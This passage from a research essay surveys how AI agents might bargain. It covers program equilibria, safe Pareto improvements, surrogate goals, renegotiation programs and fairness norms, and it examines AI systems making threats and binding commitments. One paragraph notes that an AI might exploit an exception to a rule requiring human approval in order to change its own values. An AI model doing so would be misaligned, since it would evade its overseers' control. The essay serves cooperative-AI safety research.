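Another argument is that a rational agent can predict a rival by asking what it would do in the rival's place. This works only if there is a single rational choice, and in Chicken there isn't one. DiGiovanni expects that rational agents will fall into several groups, and that an agent can predict members of its own group much better than outsiders.

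He proposes that researchers ask what each agent in a bargaining game would believe about the other, and what it would do given those beliefs, instead of looking for the game's "solution". He takes this approach from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that other agents' acts are facts about an uncertain world, like natural disasters. This is the kind of theory Demski asked for, in which an agent reasons about its rivals as it reasons about everything else.

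On this approach, A could again treat B as part of its environment. Once B's program is fixed, it determines how B responds to each policy A might choose, as with AlephNeil's telepathic robots. But A has to choose its policy without knowing what those responses are, and if it tries to find out, B may be programmed to treat it worse for having looked.

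## Can agents that read each other's programs avoid costly failure?

Even if A and B choose their programs without seeing each other's, the programs can read each other before they act. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the standard model of this arrangement in 2004. In a *program game*, both players submit programs at the same time. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns an action in an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could have done better by submitting a different one.

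Macé and colleagues note that a "program" can also be a set of instructions to a human representative, or the design of a successor that will act for an agent. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) suggests that countries could similarly use climate bills whose force depends on the terms of other countries' bills.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

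The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. The economist Preston McAfee described it in 1984, and later writers named it CliqueBot. The table shows its results in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that always cooperates and one that always defects, with the row player's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
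|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Against each of these three programs, CliqueBot earns at least as much as DefectBot does, and it earns more against a copy of itself. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to submit CliqueBot, even though each cares only about its own payoff. The paperclip and staple systems can submit copies of the same program even though they aren't copies of each other.

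CliqueBot is brittle. If one designer renames a variable or adds a space, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Two designers who have the same idea independently will almost certainly write it differently and get 1 each instead of 2. To cooperate, they would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

### How two FairBots cooperate

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, however it was written. Patrick LaVictoire, Yudkowsky and colleagues studied one such program, FairBot, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014). FairBot searches for a proof, within a fixed system of mathematical logic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

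Two FairBots each cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. What each can prove depends on what the other can prove about it, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. If each tried to find out what the other would do by running it, neither would ever finish.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, the same result that led Demski and Garrabrant's program to take the $5. By the theorem, if a logical system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is the claim that both FairBots cooperate.

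1. Suppose there were a proof of P. It would contain a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, so the first would find that proof and cooperate. The second would cooperate for the same reason, and P would be true.
2. This reasoning uses only the text of the two programs, so the logical system can reproduce it. The system therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
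4. Each FairBot eventually finds the proof and cooperates.

The theorem used in the third step has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can then check the proof and so prove that S is provable. Combining this with S itself gives a proof of P, and by the second step above, P is true. This shows that if S is provable, then P is true, which is what S states. We have therefore proved S, and P follows.

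FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate too, so it can't be exploited as long as the logic proves only true statements. It will find no such proof about DefectBot, so it defects. Its weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would give it a higher payoff, as it did against the painted rock. LaVictoire and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against DefectBot.

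Real programs can't search for proofs forever. In 2019, Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources, which lets FairBots cooperate with each other if their search is long enough. The same year, Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AI systems, found a way to do without proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. The chain of simulations must end because at each step there is some chance that the program cooperates without simulating. If that chance is 5%, a player who submits DefectBot against this program averages 1.1, compared with 2 for submitting a copy of it.

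### The programs can enforce any bargain

Programs that read each other can also sustain outcomes far worse than mutual cooperation. Roughly, the folk theorem for program games says that an outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Tennenholtz proved a version in 2004, and Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and two colleagues proved one in 2010 for conditional commitments that can use shared random signals.

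The proof uses a program like CliqueBot. Both players submit the same program, which assigns each of them a part in the chosen outcome and punishes anyone who submits a different text. In the game of Chicken, a driver can get at most −1 against an opponent that always holds course. The programs can therefore sustain A holding course while B swerves, the reverse, or a coin toss between the two. They can even sustain both drivers crashing deliberately one time in twenty and swerving otherwise. Each driver then gets −0.5 on average, while a driver who submitted anything else would get at most −1.

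In the steel yard, if a fight would leave both systems with nothing, the programs can sustain every possible division. This solves the problem of enforcing a division, but the systems still have to settle on the same one. A program that enforces a 70% share for A and one that enforces an equal split belong to different equilibria.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show how agents that read each other's programs can still fail, using the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. Suppose each employer expects the other's program to insist on its own favourite slot, but to give way to any program that never gives way. The best reply is a program that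 never gives way, so both employers submit one and both get 0.

Each employer chose the best program given its beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. Economists call this a *subjective equilibrium*, which is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium and more realistic for rivals who have never met.

### Making failure cheaper

Reading each other's code might reduce what rivals lose when they fail to agree, even if it can't ensure that they agree. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer developed this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. For example, two countries might instruct their negotiators to bargain as before, but to replace any war with a lottery that gives each side the same odds of winning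 as the war would have. This is a variant of DiGiovanni's mock fight.

The countries can make such a change without agreeing on a fair division. Neither has to soften its demands, so neither loses bargaining power. But they have to agree on the odds, which was also the difficulty with the mock fight.

A *surrogate goal* avoids the need for a joint lottery. An agent that expects threats gives its successor an additional goal that the agent itself doesn't care about, hoping that rivals will threaten that goal instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the following year.

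Suppose B demands 3 units of steel from A and threatens an attack that would destroy 7 units of A's steel and use up fuel worth 1 unit to B. A gives in to such threats 60% of the time, and B attacks whenever A refuses. On average, A loses 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.6 units, and B gains 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 units.

A now builds a successor that considers a bonfire of B's fuel as bad as losing 7 units of steel, though the fire harms nothing A values. B can threaten to burn fuel worth 0.9, and the successor gives in 60% of the time, as before. B's average gain rises slightly, to 1.44. A's average loss, measured by its original goal, falls from 4.6 to 1.8, because when the successor refuses, B just burns the fuel. Both sides do at least as well as before, whatever the chance of giving in.

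The reactions to the two kinds of threat have to match closely. If the successor gave in to bonfire threats only 40% of the time, B would gain just 0.66 by making one, so it would go back to threatening the steel. If the successor gave in more often than before, A would hand over more steel than it used to. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the successor slightly more likely to give in to threats against the surrogate, to compensate the rival for any doubt about whether it will respond. It adds that an agent needn't change its goals in general, as long as it responds to both kinds of threat in the same way.

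Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make agents built on language models react to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat against the person they represent. They tested four methods based on prompting, fine-tuning (further training) and scaffolding (code around the model that controls how it handles each case). The scaffolding methods did best, and fine-tuning also did better than simple prompting. This suggests that telling a model to care about burning money is a poor way to give it a surrogate goal. The result concerns only the target's behaviour, though. For a surrogate goal to work, the rival must also notice the change and redirect its threats.

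### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues build safe Pareto improvements directly into the programs that bargain. A *renegotiation program* contains a default program, which is whatever the player would have submitted anyway, and a proposal for replacing bad outcomes. It runs as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it plays its default.
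2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise, it sticks to the default outcome.

In the meeting example, both programs could replace any clash with slot 3, so each employer gets 1 instead of 0. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a grimmer case, in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they still make the same demands and fail to agree, but then struggle for control without the device.

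Using such a program doesn't leave a player worse off, provided nobody treats it worse merely for being willing to renegotiate. If the other side doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, both sides play their defaults and the player gets what it would have got anyway. If the proposals match, it does at least as well.

But the players may propose different improvements, and then they face the original problem again in choosing between them. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the *selection problem* for safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the clash. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal within the overlap. The players have no reason to disagree about this rule, because they can cancel any advantage it gives one side by changing the sets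 they announce.

### Demands for 70% and 50%

Suppose A's default program demands 70% of a resource and B's demands 50%. If neither gives way, they go to war. The war destroys the resource, and each side loses equipment worth half as much. If the resource is worth 100, each side ends up at −50.

Every division that uses the whole resource is efficient. A's least preferred efficient division gives B everything and is worth 0 to A. Likewise, B's least preferred is worth 0 to B. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of payoffs, (0, 0), the *Pareto meet minimum*. Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, both sides will be willing to use programs that guarantee them at least this much.

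To avoid war, A adds to its announced set every outcome in which B gets exactly 0 and A gets 0 or more. B adds every outcome in which A gets exactly 0 and B gets 0 or more. These additions overlap only where both get 0. The resource may go unused, but each side is 50 better off than it would be in a war.

A seems to risk nothing by making this addition, because none of the new outcomes gives B more than B would get by surrendering the whole resource. A's program also chooses what to add only after calculating what it would otherwise have got from B's program, so the addition never replaces an outcome that is better for A. But if A also offered an equal split whenever they clashed, B might refuse everything else to get it.

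The two sides can do better than the guarantee if they announce larger sets. Macé and colleagues illustrate the method with sets that cap the other side's payoff. A might accept any outcome that gives B no more than 30, which is what A's demand would have left for B. B might accept any outcome that gives A no more than 50. The only efficient point in the overlap gives A 50 and B 30. This wastes 20, but the two sides get a total of 80 instead of −100.

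The guarantee is much weaker than this, and it matters only when conflict is worse than getting nothing. If a fight destroyed half the resource and left each side with 25 on average, both would already be above the minimum and the theorem would add nothing. The guarantee is most useful against the worst disasters. Two countries that would each rather yield to any demand than be annihilated would avoid annihilation. In Chicken, the guarantee would raise both drivers' payoffs from −10 to at least −1.

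More rounds of renegotiation can't improve the guarantee if the players hold certain beliefs about each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe players who must each concede something in every round, but who each think the other will probably concede nearly everything in the last one. Each therefore offers as little as possible, and they finish barely above the minimum.

### Does each side have its own reason to take part?

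The theorem assumes that both sides know all the payoffs, choose their programs independently and can read each other's programs exactly. A side that is indifferent between announcing a larger set and a smaller one must announce the larger. The rule for choosing an outcome from the overlap must also never leave either side worse off when they add outcomes that both like at least as much as the rule's original choice.

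The most doubtful assumption is that each side is certain the other won't respond to its fallback offer by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the other side would have no reason to. But the researcher Lukas Finnveden objects that an opponent has less to lose by being aggressive, because the program offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however aggressively. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues developed the theorem, now accepts this objection.

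For example, suppose B can either settle for a certain 50 or demand 90, which A might refuse. If refusal means war, worth −50 to B, the larger demand is worthwhile only if the chance that A gives way is above 71%. If A's program would replace war with an outcome worth 0 to B, that threshold falls to 56%. A's offer to replace war therefore makes a clash less harmful but more likely, and A may do better not to make it.

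The natural fix is for A to offer the fallback only if B demands no more than it would have without the offer. The Center thinks this is straightforward but has not yet confirmed that the mathematics works. Until it does, the theorem is best read as showing that the guarantee holds if nobody exploits the offer. It does not establish whether rational rivals would refrain from exploiting it.

The meaning of "no more than it would have demanded" is also unsettled. Suppose B demands 60% whether or not A takes part in the scheme. B hasn't exploited A by the standard the Center calls *participation independence*. But B may have chosen 60% because it expected A to take part, and would have demanded only 50% if it had known that A wouldn't. In that case, B violates a stricter standard, *foreknowledge independence*. The difference matters if A stays out, because B's higher demand then makes a real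 war more likely. Some researchers consider the stricter standard important, but the Center says the precise argument for it is unclear.

Oesterheld also questions why agents should compare only the default program and its improved version. A program that demands 70% and falls back to a harmless result is better than one that demands 70% and goes to war, but a program that demands 50% might be better than either. DiGiovanni and colleagues respond with an improvement that a player can apply to any program, including the one that demands 50%.

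The theorem also assumes that the agents choose independently, which limits where it applies. Macé and colleagues specify that each agent must either treat its own choice as negligible evidence about the other's or ignore such evidence, as a causal decision theorist would. The evidential reasoners in Treutlein's model do neither. An agent might also violate the assumption by announcing its program early to influence its rival's. The Center reports unpublished work in which the core argument didn't seem to depend on simultaneous choice, but it lists the question as open.

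### When the code can't be checked

A renegotiation program must be able to check what the other program would have done in circumstances that never arose. If B could hide part of its code, it could raise its demand from 40% to 50% after seeing A's offer, then claim that it had demanded 50% all along. A would then have good reason to withdraw the offer. Even a delay in checking is dangerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60%, and only afterwards discover that the other has done the same.

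A surrogate goal may require less transparency. If A hands all its bargaining over to a successor with the new goal, B might only need to verify the change of goal and the handover, not how A would have responded to every possible program. The Center presents this as an idea to investigate.

Agents can also rely on promises that others can check only after the event. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that use such promises and examines, in three settings, how hard it is to determine whether an improvement exists. Some versions of the problem can be solved efficiently, but others are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. AI systems that can't inspect each other's code might therefore still find an improvement, although the search could take too long in complicated games.

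### Commitments that close off the option

The Center expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, since everyone gains from them. It worries that early systems, or the people who run them, will make commitments that rule these improvements out. For example, a system that has bound itself to carry out its threats exactly as stated can't later agree to settle a conflict by lottery instead of war.

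A safety rule could also prevent a system from ever adopting a surrogate goal. For example, developers might sensibly forbid their system to change its values without human approval, but a war between AI systems could then kill everyone able to approve. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system has no way to consult a human. This exception would need careful drafting, because a system that wanted to change its values for other reasons could try to exploit it.

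Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If A adopts the surrogate goal first, a successor that really minds bonfires decides how much to demand, and it has a reason to be moderate. If A fixes its demands first, it can demand as much as it likes, because it knows that any threats will later fall on something it doesn't care about. A rival that understands this may refuse to redirect its threats. Agents are therefore under pressure to commit early, as they are in commitment races, although a hasty surrogate goal is much less dangerous than a hasty demand.

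There is little evidence about how current models would handle these choices. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk report, from informal experience, that models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even when given substantial background material. They plan to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, fail to suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable, or are overconfident about disputed points in the theory. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for these tests and a rough standard for which failures count as unambiguous. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that a benchmark for understanding and reasoning about SPIs is under construction, but that a shortage of people is slowing the work.

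## Can agents settle when they disagree about what is fair?

Two agents can fail to agree even if neither wants to exploit the other. In the matter-sharing example, A may think Nash's solution is fair, which gives it 0.667 of the stock, while B thinks Kalai and Smorodinsky's is fair, which gives A 0.618. If both insist, they get nothing, the same outcome as if each had tried to exploit the other.

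If B always gave way to avoid this, every agent that deals with B would have a reason to adopt a theory of fairness that favours itself. B needs a response that often leads to a deal but doesn't reward the other side for asking for more.

### Refusing just often enough

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) proposes such a response for a game in which a Proposer suggests how to split $10 and a Responder accepts or refuses. If the Responder refuses, both get nothing. A Responder that reasons causally accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, so a Proposer who knows this offers $1.

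Suppose instead that the Responder considers $5 fair. If it refuses every lower offer, it will get nothing from a Proposer who honestly thinks $4.99 is a fair offer, but if it accepts every lower offer, it will receive low offers. Yudkowsky's Responder therefore accepts low offers some of the time. When the Proposer demands $6, the Responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the Proposer expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 and would do better by demanding $5.

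Under this policy, the Responder expects about 4 × 5/6 = $3.33, although it could have had $4 for certain. The pair lose the whole $10 about one time in six.

Yudkowsky suggests accepting an offer of *q* dollars with probability 5/(10 − *q*), raised to the power 1.01. The exponent makes the Proposer's expected gain fall slightly as the offer gets worse. The table compares this rule with how often people accepted each offer in an experiment he cites.

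| Offer | Rule accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | People accept | Proposer expects from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers much more than the rule in the table prescribes. Yudkowsky thinks this may be sensible if some Responders are soft. Suppose most Responders have a 70% chance of accepting $3, which gives the Proposer $4.90 on average, but soft ones have a 90% chance, which gives $6.30. If more than one Responder in 14 is soft, a Proposer who can't tell them apart should offer $3 rather than $5. Under the table's rule, about one in 80 would be enough, so such a small penalty works only if almost everyone applies it.

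People accept $2 far more readily when the experimenter has forbidden any higher offer. This fits the reasoning behind the rule, since refusing can't discourage low offers from a Proposer who had no choice. For the same reason, Yudkowsky says, nobody should reject a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. Neither the field's yield nor the river's flooding of B's factory depends on what people will accept.

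In the steel yard, B can accept A's demand with a probability just under 0.618/0.667, or 93%. A's expected utility is then slightly less than the 0.618 that B considers fair. B's expected utility is 0.535, compared with 0.577 if it always accepted, and the talks fail about 7% of the time. The calculation uses only the ratio between two of A's possible gains, so the agents don't need a common unit of utility, but B must know A's utility function.

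The rule leads to larger losses when failure is worse than getting nothing. In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver might consider a coin toss fair, which gives each side 0 on average. Against an opponent that never swerves, this driver should swerve with a probability just under 10/11, so that the opponent averages slightly less than 0. The driver then averages about −1.82, compared with −1 if it always swerved, and about one meeting in 11 ends in a crash. If the crash stands for a war that destroys both sides, that may be far too often.

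### Accepting less if the other side does too

An earlier post by Yudkowsky, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, has agents settle on an agreement that is worse for both instead of refusing at random. In its example, a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, constant cooperation gives each agent 12 and constant defection gives each 8. The first agent thinks (12, 12) is fair, and the second thinks (11, 13) is. Agreeing to (11, 13) would reward the second agent for its opinion. The first can safely agree to (10, 11), because the second would then get 11, less than the 12 it would have got by accepting the first agent's view.

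Each agent prepares a list of deals that starts with the one it considers fair. Every later deal is worse for the other side than the one before, and may be worse for the agent itself. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two lists should meet at some deal that is better than constant defection.

Stuart Armstrong proposed in a comment that each agent's idea of fairness should determine only what the *other* agent gets. Here the first agent would get 11 and the second 12, which is better for both than (10, 11). However, an agent could then reduce the other's payoff without reducing its own, and another commenter pointed out that a slightly spiteful agent would do so. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, an agent that claims more also reduces its own payoff.

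All these methods can leave the agents inside the Pareto frontier. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can both reach the frontier and remove agents' incentive to lie about their utility functions. B had such an incentive under Nash's solution. Yudkowsky aimed to remove the reward for lying while giving up as little efficiency as possible.

### Fair sets

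Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues developed a general version of this idea in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). Each player has a *fair set*, which contains the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. This set can include outcomes in which the player exploits others. The bargaining procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's fair set.

For this to work, the fair sets have to overlap. Garrabrant and colleagues guarantee this by placing three requirements on each player. Whatever strategies the others use, the player must have at least one response that it considers fair. Any mixture of two fair responses must also be fair, and the fair responses must not change abruptly when the others' strategies change slightly. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, there is then an outcome in which every player's strategy is a fair response to the rest.

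The set of such outcomes is closed and bounded, so it contains some that are best for the first player. Among these, we pick the ones best for the second player, and so on. The outcome that remains can't be improved for one player without leaving the common set or making another player worse off.

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q* and get 2*q* − *p* and 2*p* − *q*. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If each player considers an outcome fair as long as the other doesn't get more, both consider it fair only if they cooperate with equal probability. The best such outcome for both is certain cooperation.

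Now suppose each player thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Whenever it gets less than 1.1, it wants the other to lose a tenth of that shortfall from its 0.8. Both players are then at their limits when each gets a payoff *u* such that

*u* = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − *u*).

This gives each player *u* = 0.77, although both could have had 1. The outcome is Pareto optimal among those that both consider fair, which do not include mutual cooperation. If one player gave in, it would get 0.8 and the other would get 1.1. A player that refuses to give in therefore loses only 0.03, while its opponent loses 0.33.

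The project is named after a kind of oracle that programs can consult. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. More than one set of answers can be consistent with the same programs. For example, two programs might both cooperate if the oracle predicts cooperation and both defect if it predicts defection. A *cooperative oracle* is a reflective oracle whose answers are roughly Pareto optimal for the programs. This solves equilibrium selection for programs that share the oracle, but rivals would first have to agree to use it.

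The procedure also doesn't protect a player that sets no limits. If one player considers its own cooperation enough to make an outcome fair, every outcome in the common set is Pareto optimal, and the procedure doesn't determine whether the other player cooperates or exploits the first.

Bystanders can also cause problems. A sequel in the *Cooperative Oracles* series adds a third player that can't act and loses whatever the other two gain between them, which makes every outcome Pareto optimal, including mutual defection. The sequel solves this by letting players ignore anyone whose actions don't affect them. But a commenter pointed out that the problem returns if the third player can give one of the others an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility. The author agreed that the theory needed a better account of when one player depends on another. Garrabrant later said that he didn't plan to return to the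 subject and that Diffractor, who devised the ROSE value, had been working on it.

### An experiment with different norms

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested whether learning agents fail in this way. They had in mind companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without first agreeing on what the systems should consider fair.

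Their simplest game has two players who must choose the same concert, Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. Three reasonable principles lead to different outcomes. Maximizing the total payoff selects Bach, maximizing the worse-off player's payoff selects Stravinsky, and Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of the average payoffs, selects a coin toss between them. If the payoffs were (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, every impartial principle would select a coin toss.

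Most of the agents learned by *amTFT*, short for approximate Markov tit-for-tat. An amTFT agent learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing, and switches to punishment when it detects that the other player is cheating. Earlier researchers had trained the cooperative policy to maximise the players' total reward. Stastny and colleagues let it maximise any *welfare function*, a formula that scores outcomes for the group. They used two welfare functions, the total reward and the total reward minus a penalty for inequality.

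They also tested a method called LOLA, in which each agent takes account of how its behaviour will change what the other learns. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but in the concert game separate training runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In the games with several fair outcomes, agents did slightly worse with separately trained partners that had the same welfare function, and much worse with partners that had a different one.

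The most detailed results come from a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. They can collect some coins only by moving onto them together, which produces the highest total but favours one player. Either player can collect the other coins alone, so the disadvantaged player can use them to catch up. The table shows how well pairs of amTFT agents did. A score of 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the welfare functions, and 0 is a complete breakdown. The "flexible" agents could use either function.

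| First player's norm | Second player: total reward | Second player: less inequality | Second player: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

These are average scores, so they don't show how often a pair failed. Agents with different norms scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably because each agent's norm favoured itself in the first and the other agent in the second. Disagreement about fairness seems harmful mainly when it coincides with self-interest. The amTFT agents also sometimes mistook an opponent's attempt to reduce inequality for cheating and punished it.

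A flexible agent follows what Stastny and colleagues call a *norm-adaptive* policy. It starts with one welfare function from its list and picks again at random if it finds that its opponent is following another on the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of its norms. Making the first player flexible raised the lowest score from 0.12 to 0.91, while making only the second flexible raised it to 0.69. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no norm in common.

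Flexible agents can be exploited. In the concert game, if the first player will accept either concert and the second insists on Stravinsky, the first gets 2 instead of 4. Stastny and colleagues didn't train agents to exploit flexible opponents, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a learning rival would discover this strategy. They do prove that exploitability is hard to avoid. If following each norm is an equilibrium, a player that insists on its own norm in a clash can't get more than the other player's norm would have given it. Otherwise, it would gain by departing from the other norm, and that norm wouldn't be an equilibrium. In the concert game, two stubborn players can therefore get at most 2 and 1, the outcome Armstrong's proposal would give them. An agent that does better than this against players with many different norms must be exploitable by some of those players.

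The experiment shows that well-meaning agents can fail, but not how often real ones would. The agents knew each other's rewards exactly, and the researchers wrote the list of norms by hand. They also discarded some training runs, including runs in the concert game where agents that were supposed to maximise the total reward had settled on Stravinsky.

### Later evidence from language models

Language models might disagree less because they learn from much the same human writing. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) offers some support for this in its survey of earlier work, which cites research finding that language models acquire a tendency towards fair bargains from their initial training on text. But this tendency may not last. In another study the survey cites, further training to maximise reward destroyed the symmetry between negotiators who were dividing a set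 of items. The survey concludes that developers can't rely on training alone and should enforce fairness constraints during negotiation.

*From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models as buyers and sellers on 160 tasks. The models usually reached agreement easily, but rarely on the outcomes that bargaining theory recommends. Claude came within 5% of the Pareto frontier 21.2% of the time, more often than any other model, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4, but many of Claude's agreements were lopsided. For both models, only 8–9% of results were both this close to the frontier and fair by the benchmark's standard, which at the frontier means that each side gets at least about 28% of the gains.

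Different kinds of bargainers may also follow different norms. In the trading games in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people tended to offer one chip for each one they requested, even though they had almost no reputation to protect. Agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, offered more than they requested. Agents that used explicit statistical calculation made less generous offers, which other players often rejected, but they still earned the most. An unyielding strategy can therefore do well when enough other players are generous, as Yudkowsky's argument about soft Responders implies.

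One proposal is that AI systems discuss norms directly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that AI negotiators without a shared understanding of values will be prone to serious failures. It suggests that language models could make commitments to each other in terms of values, without revealing their utility functions or source code. This would suit two systems that honestly disagree, but it is unclear how either could check that the other was sincere.

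### Would advanced agents agree on what is fair?

Yudkowsky argues that views of fairness would converge under his rule because an agent does best when it accurately estimates what others consider fair. If it claims more than others think it deserves, they refuse more often, and if it claims less, it gives away part of its share. Fairness then works like a Schelling point, even though nobody has derived it from first principles.

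Human behaviour gives the argument some support, since 85% of Proposers in experiments offer at least $4 out of $10. But experiments in small-scale societies have produced very different results, which vary with how each society is organised. The $10 game is also unusually easy, because both players value the same money and an equal split is obvious. For A and B, "equal" could mean equal amounts of steel, equal fractions of each side's best possible gain, or the outcome with the largest product of gains.

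DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that there is little reason to expect all capable agents to adopt the same policy. Better reasoning usually leads agents to similar methods because some methods work better than others. But in bargaining, the best method depends on whom an agent meets. A system whose early rivals mostly gave way would learn a different lesson from one whose early rivals mostly stood firm, and both lessons could be correct for the rivals each system faced. Systems might also have to bargain over high stakes before they are capable enough to have worked out which method to use.

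A rival may also have fixed its demand regardless of the other agent's policy, as in a commitment race. A commenter replied to DiGiovanni that an agent may have good evidence that most others accept only roughly fair divisions. DiGiovanni answered that a rival can use the same reasoning, because if it is known to insist on a large share, others have a reason to make compatible demands.

Yudkowsky's lists of progressively worse deals have the same weakness that Finnveden found in renegotiation programs, because they also make conflict less damaging. DiGiovanni imagines a paperclip maximiser that refuses to take part in the scheme because it expects a friendly system to demand more if it joins and to back down if it doesn't.

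DiGiovanni doesn't expect extreme demands to be the norm. Fair demands are safer because more kinds of agent will accept them, and evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetry. Both reasons make rough agreement plausible among systems that learn from people and bargain often, but they are weaker for a system with unusual values that can gain a lot from one large negotiation. Even among fair-minded systems, these reasons don't determine whether A should get 0.667 or 0.618 of the stock. Yudkowsky's rule is most useful for small differences like this one, where it replaces certain failure with a 7% risk.

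Because some risk remains, DiGiovanni warns developers against training systems to follow a fair policy with no other safeguards. One such safeguard is a harmless fallback. In Chicken, suppose both drivers have agreed to replace any crash with an outcome worth −1 to each. A fair-minded driver now has to refuse to swerve just over half the time to stop an opponent from gaining by holding course. But refusing no longer leaves it worse off, because when the opponent holds course, it gets −1 whether it swerves or not.

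## Can an agent learn to agree with rivals by treating them as part of its environment?

Systems that share a yard for years may be able to reach an agreement by trial and error, without first deciding what is fair. Each can make a demand, see what the other does and adjust its next demand. A would then learn about B much as it learns about the weather, and an agreement would be whatever stable pattern of behaviour their learning produces.

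### When a game becomes a one-agent problem

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, usually models the world as a *Markov decision process*, a set of states with fixed probabilities for the reward and next state that follow each action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) examines when a game with several players reduces to such a process. It does if all the other players follow fixed policies. The remaining player can then treat them as part of the world, and its best policy is a best response to theirs. The others can have finite memories, because the player can count the contents of those memories as part of the state. If it can't observe the contents, it has to infer them from what the others do.

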